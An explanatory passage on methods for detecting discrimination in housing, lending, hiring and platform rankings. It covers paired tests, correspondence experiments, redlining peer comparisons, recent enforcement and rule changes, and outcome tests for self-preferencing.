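HUD has sponsored national paired-testing studies about once a decade since 1977. In 17.2 per cent of the 1989 rental tests that paired a Black and a white tester, agents told only the white tester that the advertised home was available. Subtracting the tests in which they told only the Black tester reduced the apparent discrimination by about two thirds, to 5.5 percentage points.

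The 2012 study included more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) found that agents rarely refused to see minority testers or told them that nothing was available. The main difference was in how many homes agents mentioned. The table shows how often one tester in a rental test heard about more homes than the other, using figures from *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015).

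| Minority tester | White tester heard about more (gross) | Minority tester heard about more | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9.0 |
| Hispanic | 29.1% | 16.2% | 12.8 |
| Asian | 27.0% | 18.1% | 8.8 |

Overall, agents told Black renters of 11.4 per cent fewer homes than equally qualified white renters, and told Black buyers of 17.0 per cent fewer than equally qualified white buyers. A single customer could not notice this, because an agent who mentions one home instead of two has not visibly refused anything.

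Turner and colleagues emphasise the net measure and describe it as a conservative lower bound. Pitingolo and Ross examined whether it is too low because agents might steer white customers away from homes in minority neighbourhoods. They concluded that such steering was far too rare to explain the large difference between the gross and net figures. A pilot of three-person tests also found no sign that the net measure understated discrimination. The evidence favours the net measure, although the pilot covered only two sites.

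Another reason the results may understate discrimination is that the testers were all clearly well qualified. Turner and colleagues cite research suggesting that borderline applicants face more discrimination, and the loan records in the Boston Fed study suggested the same.

### Tests of mortgage lenders

Ross also reports on the National Fair Housing Alliance's tests of mortgage lenders. In 16 per cent of the Chicago tests, only the white tester received a quote. Subtracting the tests in which only the Black tester received one gives a net figure of 13 points. In Atlanta both figures were 25, so no Black tester received a quote when their white partner did not. The Alliance used public mortgage data to choose which lenders to test, so these rates do not describe lenders in general.

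A correspondence test replaces the testers with written enquiries from invented people, which makes it cheaper and easier to control. For *Discrimination in mortgage lending*, Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) e-mailed loan originators, the staff who arrange mortgages, to ask about loans. They varied the client's credit score and race, using names to signal race. On net, 1.8 per cent of originators discriminated by failing to reply. The originators also gave white clients more details about loans and were more likely to follow up with them. Martin, Hanson and Hawley (2016) add in a summary of the work, *African Americans have a harder time getting mortgage information compared to whites*, that replies to clients with "black" names came more slowly.

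A net rate of 1.8 per cent is small, but it covers only the first message in a long process. Neither set of tests reached a formal application, and an underwriting model usually makes its decision after one is submitted. The results therefore provide evidence about loan officers but little about the model.

### From an average gap to individual firms

The housing group cannot learn from a market-wide average whether one particular lender discriminates. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed a correspondence experiment large enough to investigate firms individually. They sent about 83,600 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They planned to apply for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and to send eight applications per job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and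 one with a distinctively white name, and also assigned work histories, education and other details at random.

Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The gap averaged 2.1 percentage points but varied widely across firms. After removing the effect of chance, Kline and colleagues estimated that its standard deviation across firms was 1.9 points, and that the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

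Singling out firms creates a new risk of false accusations. If none of the 108 firms discriminated, and the researchers accused every firm whose gap was significant at the 5 per cent level, they would still accuse about five. Kline and colleagues instead limited the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accused firms that are innocent. In a simplified form,

$$\text{false discovery rate} \approx \frac{\text{number of innocent firms} \times \text{chance of accusing each one}}{\text{number of firms accused}}$$

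Suppose that 54 of the 108 firms are innocent and that each of these has a 2 per cent chance of being accused. We would then expect about 1.1 false accusations. If 23 firms are accused in total, the false discovery rate is 1.1/23, or just under 5 per cent.

With the expected share of false positives limited to 5 per cent, Kline and colleagues flagged 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants. They expected at least 22 of these to have a real gap, though nobody could tell which one might not. The 23 firms accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers thought the companies would be surprised to be on the list.

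The number of firms that don't discriminate is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from the results as a whole. Sex discrimination was harder to attribute to particular firms. The gap between men and women varied even more across firms than the racial gap, but a smaller share of firms seemed to discriminate by sex, so the same evidence against a firm was more likely to be a false alarm. Kline and colleagues could identify only one firm that discriminated against men and none against women.

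A regulator could apply the same calculation to the loan records of 108 lenders, but the limit would cover only false discoveries caused by chance. If the records lacked credit scores, many innocent lenders could show a gap, and the calculation would count those gaps as discoveries. Kline and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the names at random.

The experiment supports a forbidden-factor claim against particular firms. It was not designed to find their motives, though some of the results are clues. Gaps were larger in industries where staff deal with customers, which is consistent with firms catering to customers' prejudices. Gaps were much smaller at firms that contacted applicants from a central office. Other differences between the firms could explain both correlations.

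### The Heckman–Siegelman critique

In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that a test could mislead even if the researchers matched the applicants perfectly. Employers also care about qualities that a CV does not show. If those qualities vary more in one group than in the other, identical CVs can get different answers even though the groups are equally good on average and the employer penalises neither.

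Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets out the argument with a simple model. In slightly different notation, the chance of an interview is

$$P(\text{interview}) = \Phi\left(\frac{q - c - k}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $q$ is the value of the qualifications on the CV, $c$ is the employer's standard, $k$ is any penalty for belonging to the group, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the unseen qualities. $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose there is no penalty, and the spread is 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants.

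| CV | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1 below the standard) | 25% | 16% |
| Strong (1 above the standard) | 75% | 84% |

Someone with a weak CV needs exceptional unseen qualities to reach the standard, and these are more common in the group with the wider spread. Someone with a strong CV only needs to avoid very poor unseen qualities, which are also more common in that group. A researcher who sent only weak CVs would find a gap of 9 points against Black applicants, and one who sent only strong CVs would find a gap of the same size in favour of Black applicants. The test can also hide a real penalty. If the employer set $k$ at one third for Black applicants, their interview rate with strong CVs would fall to 75 per cent, and the gap would disappear. Heckman concluded in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that audits can find discrimination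 where there is none and disguise it where it exists.

The critique weakens a claim about aims more than it weakens a forbidden-factor claim. In the example the CVs were identical, so the name did change the employer's answer. But an employer who wanted only the most productive workers could have produced every number in the table, so the gap does not show that the employer disliked either group. Kline and colleagues count any influence of perceived race as disparate treatment, whatever the motive. Neumark writes that, as far as he knows, legal scholars do not regard treatment based on differences in spread as discriminatory.

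Neumark's correction requires researchers to send CVs of varying quality. Better qualifications make more difference for the group with the narrower spread. In the table, moving from a weak CV to a strong one raises the value inside $\Phi$ by 2 for Black applicants and by 1.33 for white applicants. The ratio of these numbers is 1.5, so the spread is 1.5 times as wide for white applicants. Once the researcher knows this ratio, the remaining difference between the groups gives the penalty, which here is zero. The method assumes that employers value the same qualification equally in both groups, that the unseen qualities follow a bell curve, and that employers interview everyone above a fixed standard.

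Neumark applied this method to an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), CVs with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than equivalent ones with distinctively Black names. Better CVs raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names. Under Neumark's assumptions, this suggests that the unseen qualities varied more among Black applicants. If the CVs were weak by the employers' standards, this wider spread would have helped Black applicants and hidden part of the penalty for having a Black name. In his main estimates, the penalty alone reduced callbacks by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 points in the ordinary analysis.

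These larger figures are much less certain. Their standard errors are about 4 points, compared with less than 1 point for the ordinary estimate, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant. Employers may also have given Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which would violate the method's main assumption. Heckman and Siegelman raised this possibility. Neumark tested whether the qualifications all implied the same ratio and could not reject that they did, which is some reassurance.

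In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich later applied the correction to ten studies that had the necessary data. The four housing studies still showed discrimination. In the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance because the correction makes estimates less precise, rather than because there was no discrimination. Even so, an uncorrected gap in a hiring test is weaker evidence of a penalty than it first appears.

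### When an algorithm decides

Unlike two human testers, who never behave in exactly the same way, two queries to a model can be identical except for one field. If the model has no randomness and the operator has not updated it between the queries, that field must have caused any difference in the decisions, even in pairs that go against the overall pattern. If changing the district from west to east hurts 20 applicants and helps 10, all 30 are real effects, but the net measure would count only 10.

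The Heckman–Siegelman problem is also easier to handle if the model returns a price or a score. The problem arises because a yes-or-no answer shows only which side of a cut-off the applicant fell on. Neumark notes that tests of continuous outcomes, such as price quotes, are simpler to interpret, and researchers have used simultaneous shopping tests to compare prices.

However, an algorithm can respond only to what is on the form. A tester's face, accent or manner does not affect it, and neither does a name it does not use. Changing only the applicant's race would therefore not have changed the recommendations of the race-blind underwriting systems that Bhutta and colleagues studied, although those recommendations still differed slightly between similar Black and white applicants. Ross points out more generally that paired tests cannot detect a rule that is applied uniformly but puts one group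 at a disadvantage.

The auditor therefore has to vary something the model does use, such as the address, and that input may carry legitimate information. Ross describes a 1998 pilot study of home insurance that had this problem. Testers telephoned insurance agents for quotes on closely matched homes in minority and white neighbourhoods. In Phoenix, the quotes were substantially higher for homes in Hispanic neighbourhoods. But the two sets of neighbourhoods were in different rating territories, and the researchers could not rule out that a real difference in risk explained the higher quotes.

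Many decisions also involve software and people. Kline and colleagues submitted their applications through company websites, many of which ran on other firms' software. The racial gap varied little between software providers, so they thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between employers. This does not rule out a bias that all the providers share.

### Matched cases in the records

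If the housing group can't query the model, it can pair eastern and western applicants in the lender's records who have the same income, debt, loan size and so on, then calculate the gross and net measures as before.

Close matches are hard to find. The group has 400 applications from each district, which makes 160,000 possible east–west pairs. Suppose it compares six facts about each applicant and sorts each fact into five bands. That gives 15,625 combinations, and if applicants were spread evenly over them, about 10 pairs would match on all six facts. With eight facts, the expected number would be less than one. Real applicants cluster together, so the group would probably find more. Wider bands would also produce more matches, but the matched applicants would be less alike.

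More seriously, the group loses control over factors the file leaves out. Suppose it finds 100 matched pairs and again gets a split of 20 to 10. In the experiment, an accident was as likely to hurt one tester as the other, so subtraction removed the accidents on average. In the records, eastern applicants may tend to have lower credit scores than their western matches. That difference would push the results in one direction, and subtraction would not remove it. Matching on recorded facts is another form of benchmark test, with the same exposure to omitted-variable bias.

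Two logged cases that differ in a single input are as good as a pair of queries if the log contains every input the model used and the model's own output, the same version of the model handled both cases, and the model had no random element. A lender's internal log might meet these conditions, but the public mortgage file does not. Even a complete log contains only the pairs that happened to occur among real applicants.

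Records have some advantages over testers. They describe real applicants and final decisions, whereas a paired test measures only how the lender treats the people researchers send. Real borrowers may avoid a lender with a bad reputation, for example, so discrimination that testers detect may affect fewer people than one would infer from the test.

Field experiments and decision records are more useful together. The National Fair Housing Alliance used records to decide which lenders to test. In *Does Differential Treatment Translate to Differential Outcomes for Minority Borrowers?*, Martin, Hanson and Hawley (2016) started with a field experiment and matched its results to real loans in the HMDA data to see how treatment was related to outcomes. If lenders that treated Black testers worse also had larger unexplained gaps in their loan records, an auditor would have more reason to take such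 gaps seriously at untested lenders.

Even a perfect set of matched applications would miss people who never applied. When a loan officer ignores an e-mail from a Black client and the client gives up, the lender's file contains no application or denial.

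## Redlining investigations

A lender can avoid a neighbourhood without rejecting anyone who lives there, if enough residents never apply. US law treats this as a form of redlining, which means withholding a service from a neighbourhood, or discouraging residents from seeking it, because of who lives there. A lender might discourage applications by placing its branches and advertising elsewhere, or by paying staff in a way that steers them to other areas.

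None of this creates an entry in the decision records. Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications in a city, only 100 of them from districts where most residents belong to a minority, and approves 80 per cent of applications from every district. A benchmark test would find no gap in approvals. An outcome test would also find nothing wrong if the lender applied the same standard to all applicants. People who apply despite discouragement may be unusually strong candidates, which could make the lender look generous.

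An investigator therefore has to look for missing applications, which requires estimating how many there should have been. This estimate is usually based on other lenders' records.

### Comparing a lender with its peers

The Justice Department launched its Combating Redlining Initiative in October 2021. The Financial Brand's *Inside the Justice Department's Major Fair-Lending Enforcement Push* reports how Kristen Clarke, who led the department's civil rights division, described the method. Investigators first compare a lender's applications and loans in minority areas with those of similar lenders, then look at the lender's service area, branches and marketing.

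The comparison needs a market area. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires most banks to help meet the credit needs of the communities they serve, and each bank draws its own "assessment area". According to RISMedia, some lenders drew theirs to leave out every majority-Black and Hispanic census tract. An investigator who accepted such an area would find no shortfall because those tracts would be missing from the comparison, so it is safer to use a whole county or metropolitan area.

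The investigator then sorts the tracts by the make-up of their population and chooses the peers. In one case the department counted as peers all lenders that received between 50 and 200 per cent as many applications as the bank each year. For a lender with 2,000 applications a year, that means lenders with 1,000 to 4,000. The results might look like this:

| | Lender | Peers combined |
|---|---|---|
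| All applications | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| From majority-minority districts | 100 (5%) | 3,000 (15%) |
| Approval rate in those districts | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate elsewhere | 80% | 80% |

At its peers' rate, the lender would have received 300 applications from these districts, 200 more than it did. This assumes the same total number of applications. If the missing applications would have been in addition to the 1,900 from elsewhere, the shortfall is 235.

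To test whether chance could explain the shortfall, the investigator calculates

$$z = \frac{0.05 - 0.15}{\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85 / 2000}} \approx -12.5$$

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, which here is 0.8 percentage points. The shortfall is 12.5 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

This test assumes that every fair lender would draw 15 per cent of its applications from these districts, but in practice the share varies between lenders. If the peers ranged from 4 to 30 per cent, a lender at 5 per cent would be low but not exceptional, whatever the value of $z$. A lender with 20,000 applications would fail the test even at 14 per cent. An investigator should therefore check where the lender falls among its individual peers as well as how far it is from their average.

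The housing group could do all of this with the public mortgage file, because the comparison doesn't require credit scores or repayment records. But the result is only a group difference. Explaining why the applications are missing requires evidence about branches, marketing and internal messages, and outsiders can see only the branches and marketing.

### The Atlanta investigation

In 1988 *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* published Bill Dedman's series "The Color of Money". Lenders did not yet have to publish their applications, so Dedman could not compare application shares. In *Atlanta blacks losing in home loans scramble* (1988), he compared the number of loans with the number of houses instead.

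Dedman used federal reports on 109,000 home-purchase and home-improvement loans that banks and savings and loan associations made in the Atlanta area from 1981 to 1986. The study focused on 64 middle-income neighbourhoods, of which 39 were white, 14 black and 11 integrated. He left out any neighbourhood where the number of single-family houses had grown by more than 10 per cent, so that new suburbs would not inflate the figures for white neighbourhoods. Lenders made 4.0 times as many loans per 1,000 houses in the white neighbourhoods as in the black ones in 1984, 4.7 times as many in 1985 and 5.4 times as many in 1986.

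The Atlanta Journal-Constitution also compared two neighbourhoods, mostly black Gresham Park and mostly white McLendon. Gresham Park's residents had slightly higher incomes and more education. Over the six years, these lenders made 25 home-purchase loans in Gresham Park, or about 14 per 1,000 houses, and 176 in McLendon, or about 122 per 1,000.

Bankers replied that fewer homes came up for sale in black neighbourhoods. Dedman checked property records for 16 of the neighbourhoods and found that the bankers were partly right, since homes in the white areas sold twice as often. He then looked only at homes that had sold, which removes this difference, and calculated what share of the home loans came from banks and savings and loans.

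| Neighbourhoods | Share of home loans from banks and savings and loans, 1986 |
|---|---|
| Middle-income white | 35% |
| Lower-income white | 31% |
| Upper-middle-income black | 17% |
| Middle-income black | 9% |

Lenders had a larger share in poorer white areas than in richer black ones, so income does not explain this pattern. Lack of interest in borrowing does not explain it either, because buyers in the black neighbourhoods were taking out mortgages, mostly from mortgage companies. Lenders said these companies often charged more.

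The bankers also objected that the federal data left out loans by mortgage companies that the banks owned. All but one bank declined to supply those figures, so Dedman again used property records. Bank-owned companies made 20 per cent of the mortgage-company loans in middle-income white areas and 3 per cent in comparable black areas, so including these loans would probably not have closed the gap.

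The remaining explanation was that black buyers rarely applied. In *Southside treated like banks' stepchild?*, Dedman (1988) found several reasons why they might not. Loan officers visited an estate agency in a white suburb daily, while agents in black neighbourhoods said they hardly saw any. The three largest banks took applications only at their mortgage offices, and one bank's office for the mostly black south side was 20 miles south of Atlanta. Some banks refused to consider loans below $40,000, although many south-side homes sold for less.

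Loan officers' commissions may also have contributed to the gap. Most officers earned a commission on what they lent, so one $100,000 loan paid them as much as two $50,000 loans for half the work. An executive at one savings and loan said that officers would naturally go where they could earn the most for the least effort. If so, lenders were in effect choosing neighbourhoods to raise their officers' commissions, and that objective could produce a racial gap without anyone intending it. Dedman's figures don't show whether the gap came from this objective or from a wish to avoid black customers.

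Dedman ranked 15 institutions, and only the two black-owned ones lent more per home in black areas. The other 13 lent about 2 to 14 times as much per home in white areas. Comparing the banks only with each other would have flagged the worst one but missed much of the problem, because a bank with a ratio of 4 or 5 would have looked normal. Dedman could measure the shortfall that most lenders shared because he counted houses and sales.

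Wyly and Holloway (1999) repeated the comparison of middle-income neighbourhoods with data from 1992 to 1996 and found that the gap remained. Banks and savings and loans made 4.2 times as many conventional home-purchase loans per owner-occupied home in white areas, down from 5.2 times a decade earlier.

### Two federal settlements

In January 2023 City National Bank of Los Angeles agreed to pay more than $31 million to settle a Justice Department redlining case, which Fortune (2023) described as the department's largest redlining settlement up to then. The department's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) covers 2017 to 2020, when the bank received 8,593 mortgage applications in Los Angeles County. Tracts where most residents were Black or Hispanic accounted for 8 per cent of these applications, compared with 46 per cent for the bank's peers. At its peers' rate, City National would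 have received about 3,950 applications from those tracts instead of about 690.

The bank made 7 per cent of its loans in these tracts, while its peers made 44 per cent of theirs there, a gap of 37 percentage points. The gap in applications was already 38 points, so the difference arose almost entirely before the bank decided on any application, and an audit of its approvals would have missed the source.

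The department then examined the bank's conduct. Only 3 of its 37 branches in the county were in majority-Black and Hispanic tracts, although these made up 55 per cent of all tracts. One of the three had a single "relationship manager", while most branches had at least two or three, and nobody there was responsible for increasing mortgage lending nearby. The bank drew its applications largely from existing customers, who were disproportionately white.

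Internal documents showed that a 2016 assessment had rated the bank's fair-lending risk as high and increasing, partly because of redlining concerns. In April 2017 an internal review recommended more marketing and community outreach. According to the department, the bank took no meaningful action.

These documents are good evidence that the bank knew about the pattern, but weaker evidence that it wanted it. Until late 2016, City National described its mortgages as a service to its commercial, wealthy and entertainment-industry clients. In early 2017 it set out to become a general mortgage lender, but it kept marketing mainly to the same clients. A bank might have done the same just because it found rich customers more profitable. The Justice Department alleged that the discrimination was intentional. In the consent order that settled the case, the bank denied the allegations and maintained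 that it had always complied with the law.

The second case resembles the worked example. Between 2018 and 2022, Fairway Independent Mortgage Corporation received 3.7 per cent of its applications in the Birmingham, Alabama, area from majority-Black neighbourhoods, compared with 12.2 per cent for its peers. In neighbourhoods where at least 80 per cent of residents were Black, Fairway made loans at less than an eighth of its peers' rate. Courthouse News reports that Fairway agreed in October 2024 to pay $9.9 million, though the headline in the Justice Department's *Fair Lending News and Speeches* gives $8 million.

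Fairway told Martinez that it had found no significant racial gaps in its decisions after controlling for credit. Both findings could be correct, because a lender can treat its applicants equally and still receive very few applications from Black neighbourhoods.

### Disputes over peers, boundaries and demand

Courts have seldom tested these comparisons at trial. The Justice Department reported to Congress that it had filed and settled eight redlining cases in 2023 and early 2024. The first 12 settlements under the initiative totaled more than $122 million. Lenders still have reasonable objections, some of which would be hard for an auditor to answer without the power to demand internal documents.

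Lenders of the same size may serve different customers. City National aimed its mortgages at people with high net worth, and the median income in the county's majority-Black and Hispanic areas was less than half that in majority-white ones. A lender of large mortgages would get few applications from those areas even if it ignored race. The department answered that City National had the money to offer affordable loans and had told its regulator it intended to introduce an affordable loan in 2019, but never did.

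An auditor could restrict the comparison to loans of similar size, or to peers with similar products. That helps when the lender has a legitimate reason to specialise. But if the lender chose its products to avoid certain neighbourhoods, the restriction would cause included-variable bias.

The choice of tracts can matter as much as the choice of peers. City National's own review, in May 2020, found that 27 per cent of its 2018 applications came from "majority-minority" tracts, compared with 51 per cent for its peers. The bank's rate was about half its peers' by this measure and about a sixth by the department's. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, since majority-minority tracts include those where Asian residents help to make up the majority. The review also covered only one year, which may explain some of the difference.

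The department has used more than one definition. In a case against Trident, a mortgage company in the Philadelphia area, it counted Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander residents as well as Black and Hispanic ones, according to the National Law Review's *First DOJ Settlement With Nonbank Lender Exemplifies the DOJ’s Commitment*. Its other redlining settlements over the previous year had counted only Black and Hispanic residents. There may be good local reasons for this, but an investigator who chooses the definition after seeing the data can pick the one that shows the largest gap. Fixing the definition in advance, or reporting the result under every plausible definition, would prevent this. City National had a statistically significant shortfall under both definitions.

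The objection about demand is weaker than it was in Atlanta, because peers' applications are direct evidence that people in these districts want mortgages, though they do not prove that the same people would have wanted this lender's mortgages. Comparing borrowers within the districts helps here. In majority-Black and Hispanic tracts, City National made 176 loans to white residents and 113 to Black or Hispanic residents. Branch location does not easily explain that difference, but income still might.

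### People who never reach the model

When a model makes the decisions, other software often influences who applies. The number of loans in a district is roughly

$$\text{loans} = N \times r \times a \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of households that want a mortgage, $r$ is the share that the lender's marketing reaches, $a$ is the share of those that apply, and $d$ is the share of applicants that the lender approves. For simplicity, the equation ignores people who apply without seeing any marketing. The decision log gives only $d$ and the number of applications.

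Suppose 10,000 households want a mortgage in the west of a city and 10,000 in the east. A marketing model, trained to find customers who will pay high fees, shows the lender's advertisements to 30 per cent of those in the west and 5 per cent in the east. In both districts, 10 per cent of the people who see an advertisement apply, and an approval model accepts 80 per cent of applicants based only on their likelihood of repaying. The lender makes 240 loans in the west and 40 in the east.

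The approval model does what the lender says it does. An auditor could send it thousands of matched applications, or read its code, and find nothing wrong. The lender's system as a whole still favours people who pay high fees, because the marketing model has already chosen most of the applicants. To detect this, an auditor would need records of who saw the advertisements, or an outside estimate of who might have applied.

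A peer comparison can reveal that applications from the east are missing, but it does not show whether people there never saw the advertisements or saw them and were not interested, since both would reduce applications. The comparison could also fail completely if the peers bought their marketing from the same company, because they would all have the same shortfall. Dedman's use of home sales would still work. Outside mortgage lending, the auditor may have neither source, since few industries have to publish every firm's applications.

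### The law at the end of 2026

City National faced claims under the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act now offers much less protection against redlining. It prohibits discrimination against applicants, so people who never applied have relied on a rule against discouraging them from applying. Official commentary on that rule previously covered "acts or practices" as well as statements.

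The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) limits its definition of discouragement to spoken or written words and images. A sign offering credit only to people under 65 would still break the rule, but closing branches in Black neighbourhoods apparently would not, because it is not a statement. Advertising aimed at one group does not count as discouraging people outside it.

The same rule removed disparate-impact liability under the Act. A lender using a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it designed or applied the criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait, intending to help or harm people on that basis. The rule probably doesn't cover a model that learned to avoid a district without anyone choosing that result. Some commenters warned the CFPB that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove for automated credit models. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact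 liability could burden AI developers and limit the use of models to expand credit, and that the wording of the Act did not authorise it.

An industry commenter asked the Bureau to declare that lagging behind peers does not, on its own, support a claim of disparate treatment. The Bureau declined and left the question to the courts. Mortgage cases can also still be brought under the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, but that Act does not cover credit cards or ordinary car loans.

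Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. They argue that the narrower definition of discouragement makes it easier for banks to avoid minority communities, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027.

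The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the old protections stopped lenders from choosing to avoid Black communities when placing branches or marketing loans.

Federal enforcement also seems to have slowed. As of August 2026, the latest item on the Justice Department's list of fair-lending news was a redlining settlement from 7 January 2025. The department and HUD refused to share housing discrimination data for the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), the first such refusal since the series began in 1996.

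Some states are trying to fill the gap. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general affirmed in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that they would continue to enforce civil rights laws against unjustified disparate impacts, including in lending. That month, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up its own enforcement. New Jersey, which was not among the fourteen, adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

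## Studies of pricing and ranking records

Lending tests check whether decisions depend on who applicants are or where they live, but a hidden aim may involve neither. An online shop might promote its own products, a hotel site might favour the hotels that pay it most, and a seller might charge each customer the most that customer will pay. Researchers have looked for aims like these in price and ranking records, mostly by adapting the methods used for loans.

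### Testing what the stated objective leaves over

The auditor predicts each decision from the stated objective and subtracts the prediction from the actual decision to get a residual. The auditor then tests whether the residual varies with some quantity that is relevant to the suspected objective but not to the stated one.

Suppose a hotel site says that it ranks hotels by how likely customers are to book them, and an auditor suspects that it also considers its commission. One page of results might look like this:

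| Hotel | Chance of booking | Predicted position | Actual position | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 2 | 12% |
| B | 9% | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| C | 7% | 3 | 4 | 12% |
| D | 6% | 4 | 3 | 20% |
| E | 4% | 5 | 5 | 12% |

Both hotels that pay 20 per cent are one place higher than the stated objective predicts. If the pattern held over thousands of pages, chance could not explain it.

With many records the auditor would fit an equation such as

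$$d_j = a + b\,s_j + \psi z_j + e_j$$

where $d_j$ is the decision on item $j$, $s_j$ measures how well the item serves the stated objective, $z_j$ is the suspected quantity and $e_j$ is whatever remains. The result of interest is $\psi$. It is better to estimate $b$ and $\psi$ together than to fit the stated objective first and examine the residual afterwards. If commission and booking chances are correlated, fitting the stated objective alone gives it credit for some of the effect of commission.

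Price would be a poor choice of $z$, because customers care about it and a site that wanted bookings would consider it too. Commission is better because customers never see it. But hotels that pay more commission might also have better photographs, and so get more bookings than the auditor predicts. This leaves the procedure open to the same omitted-variable bias as a benchmark test. The study of guaranteed mortgages largely avoided this problem because a published fee schedule specified what default risk should add to the price.

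### What counts as a biased ranking

For platforms that rank products, the auditor needs to know what an unbiased ranking would be. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, call a ranking biased if it places some products too high for the good of consumers and sellers taken together. In their model, the platform ranks products by the index

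$$I_j = \kappa_1 \ln p_j + \kappa_2\,\delta_j + \psi\,1_j$$

where $p_j$ is the price, $\delta_j$ is how much the product appeals to consumers regardless of its position, and $1_j$ is 1 for products that the platform may favour and 0 for the rest. A platform that cares only about consumers sets $\kappa_1$ to zero. One that wants the highest total revenue for sellers gives price and appeal equal weight. Neither is biased, and nor is anything in between. Bias means that $\psi$ is not zero.

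Commission can create this bias even if nobody plans to favour particular products. Suppose a platform keeps 30 per cent of the revenue from its own products and 15 per cent from other sellers' products, and ranks everything to maximise what it keeps. A sale of its own product is then worth twice as much to it as a sale of another seller's product at the same price. In this model, that is the same as setting $\psi$ to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when the other two weights are 1.

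Reimers and Waldfogel compare two tests for $\psi$, which correspond to the benchmark and outcome tests in lending. The benchmark test regresses a product's position on its recorded features and on whether the platform owns it. The outcome test compares sales of products in the same position. If the platform's own products sell less there than other products, the platform has ranked them too high. Products in the same position should have scored about equally on the platform's index, so comparing them also reduces the problem of infra-marginality. The test assumes that a better position increases sales by the same proportion for both kinds of product.

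In simulations where the platform had information about products that the researcher lacked, the benchmark test was right 78 per cent of the time and the outcome test 98 per cent. When there was no bias, the benchmark test was right only 13 per cent of the time. The simulations favoured the outcome test to some extent, since they satisfied its main assumption and used exact sales figures.

The two tests also disagreed on real data. The table shows how far each platform seemed to move a group of products from the position the group deserved.

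| Products | Benchmark test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own e-books on its daily deals page, 2022 | 5 places too high | 43 places too high |
| Chain hotels on Expedia, 2013 | Less than 1 place too low | 2 places too low |
| Major-label songs on Spotify's new-music lists, 2017 | 1 place too high | 4 places too low |

At any given position, Amazon's own e-books sold about half as many copies as other publishers' books. This is fairly strong evidence of bias, but the size of the bias is very uncertain. Estimating the whole model gave a third estimate of the bias, 24 places. The sales figures were also estimates, and may have treated borrowed books differently from purchased ones.

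Major record labels own part of Spotify, so an auditor might expect it to favour their songs, and the benchmark test suggests that it did. But the outcome test suggests that Spotify ranked them too low, because they got 44 per cent more streams than other songs in the same position. The two tests may disagree because the figures count streams from anywhere on Spotify, not just from the list. If labels promote songs in other ways, a list meant to introduce people to new music could reasonably rank those songs lower, and total streams would be the wrong outcome to test.

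To express the result of an outcome test as a number of ranking positions, the researcher also has to know how much a better position increases sales. Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, argues that outcome-based tests measure the right thing when researchers can estimate such effects, for example from randomised exposure. Expedia's records made this estimate possible because the site had ordered the hotels randomly in 121,545 of the 399,342 searches.

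### Amazon's search results

Researchers studying Amazon's main search results have had to collect their own records. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited frequent Amazon shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. The data covered 184 people, 3,019 searches and 228,281 results.

Within the same search, Amazon's own brands appeared 6.2 places higher than other products. They also tended to be cheaper and have more reviews, which might place them higher anyway. Controlling for price, ratings, delivery, availability and how well the product matched the search reduced the advantage to 3.8 places. By the same method, the advantage from paying for an advertisement was 6.6 places. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Heinz had no significant advantage, so brand recognition does not seem to explain the higher placement of Amazon's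 brands.

Farronato and colleagues could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product. If shoppers buy Amazon's brands more often than the ratings and prices suggest, a ranking based only on what customers want would also place those brands higher.

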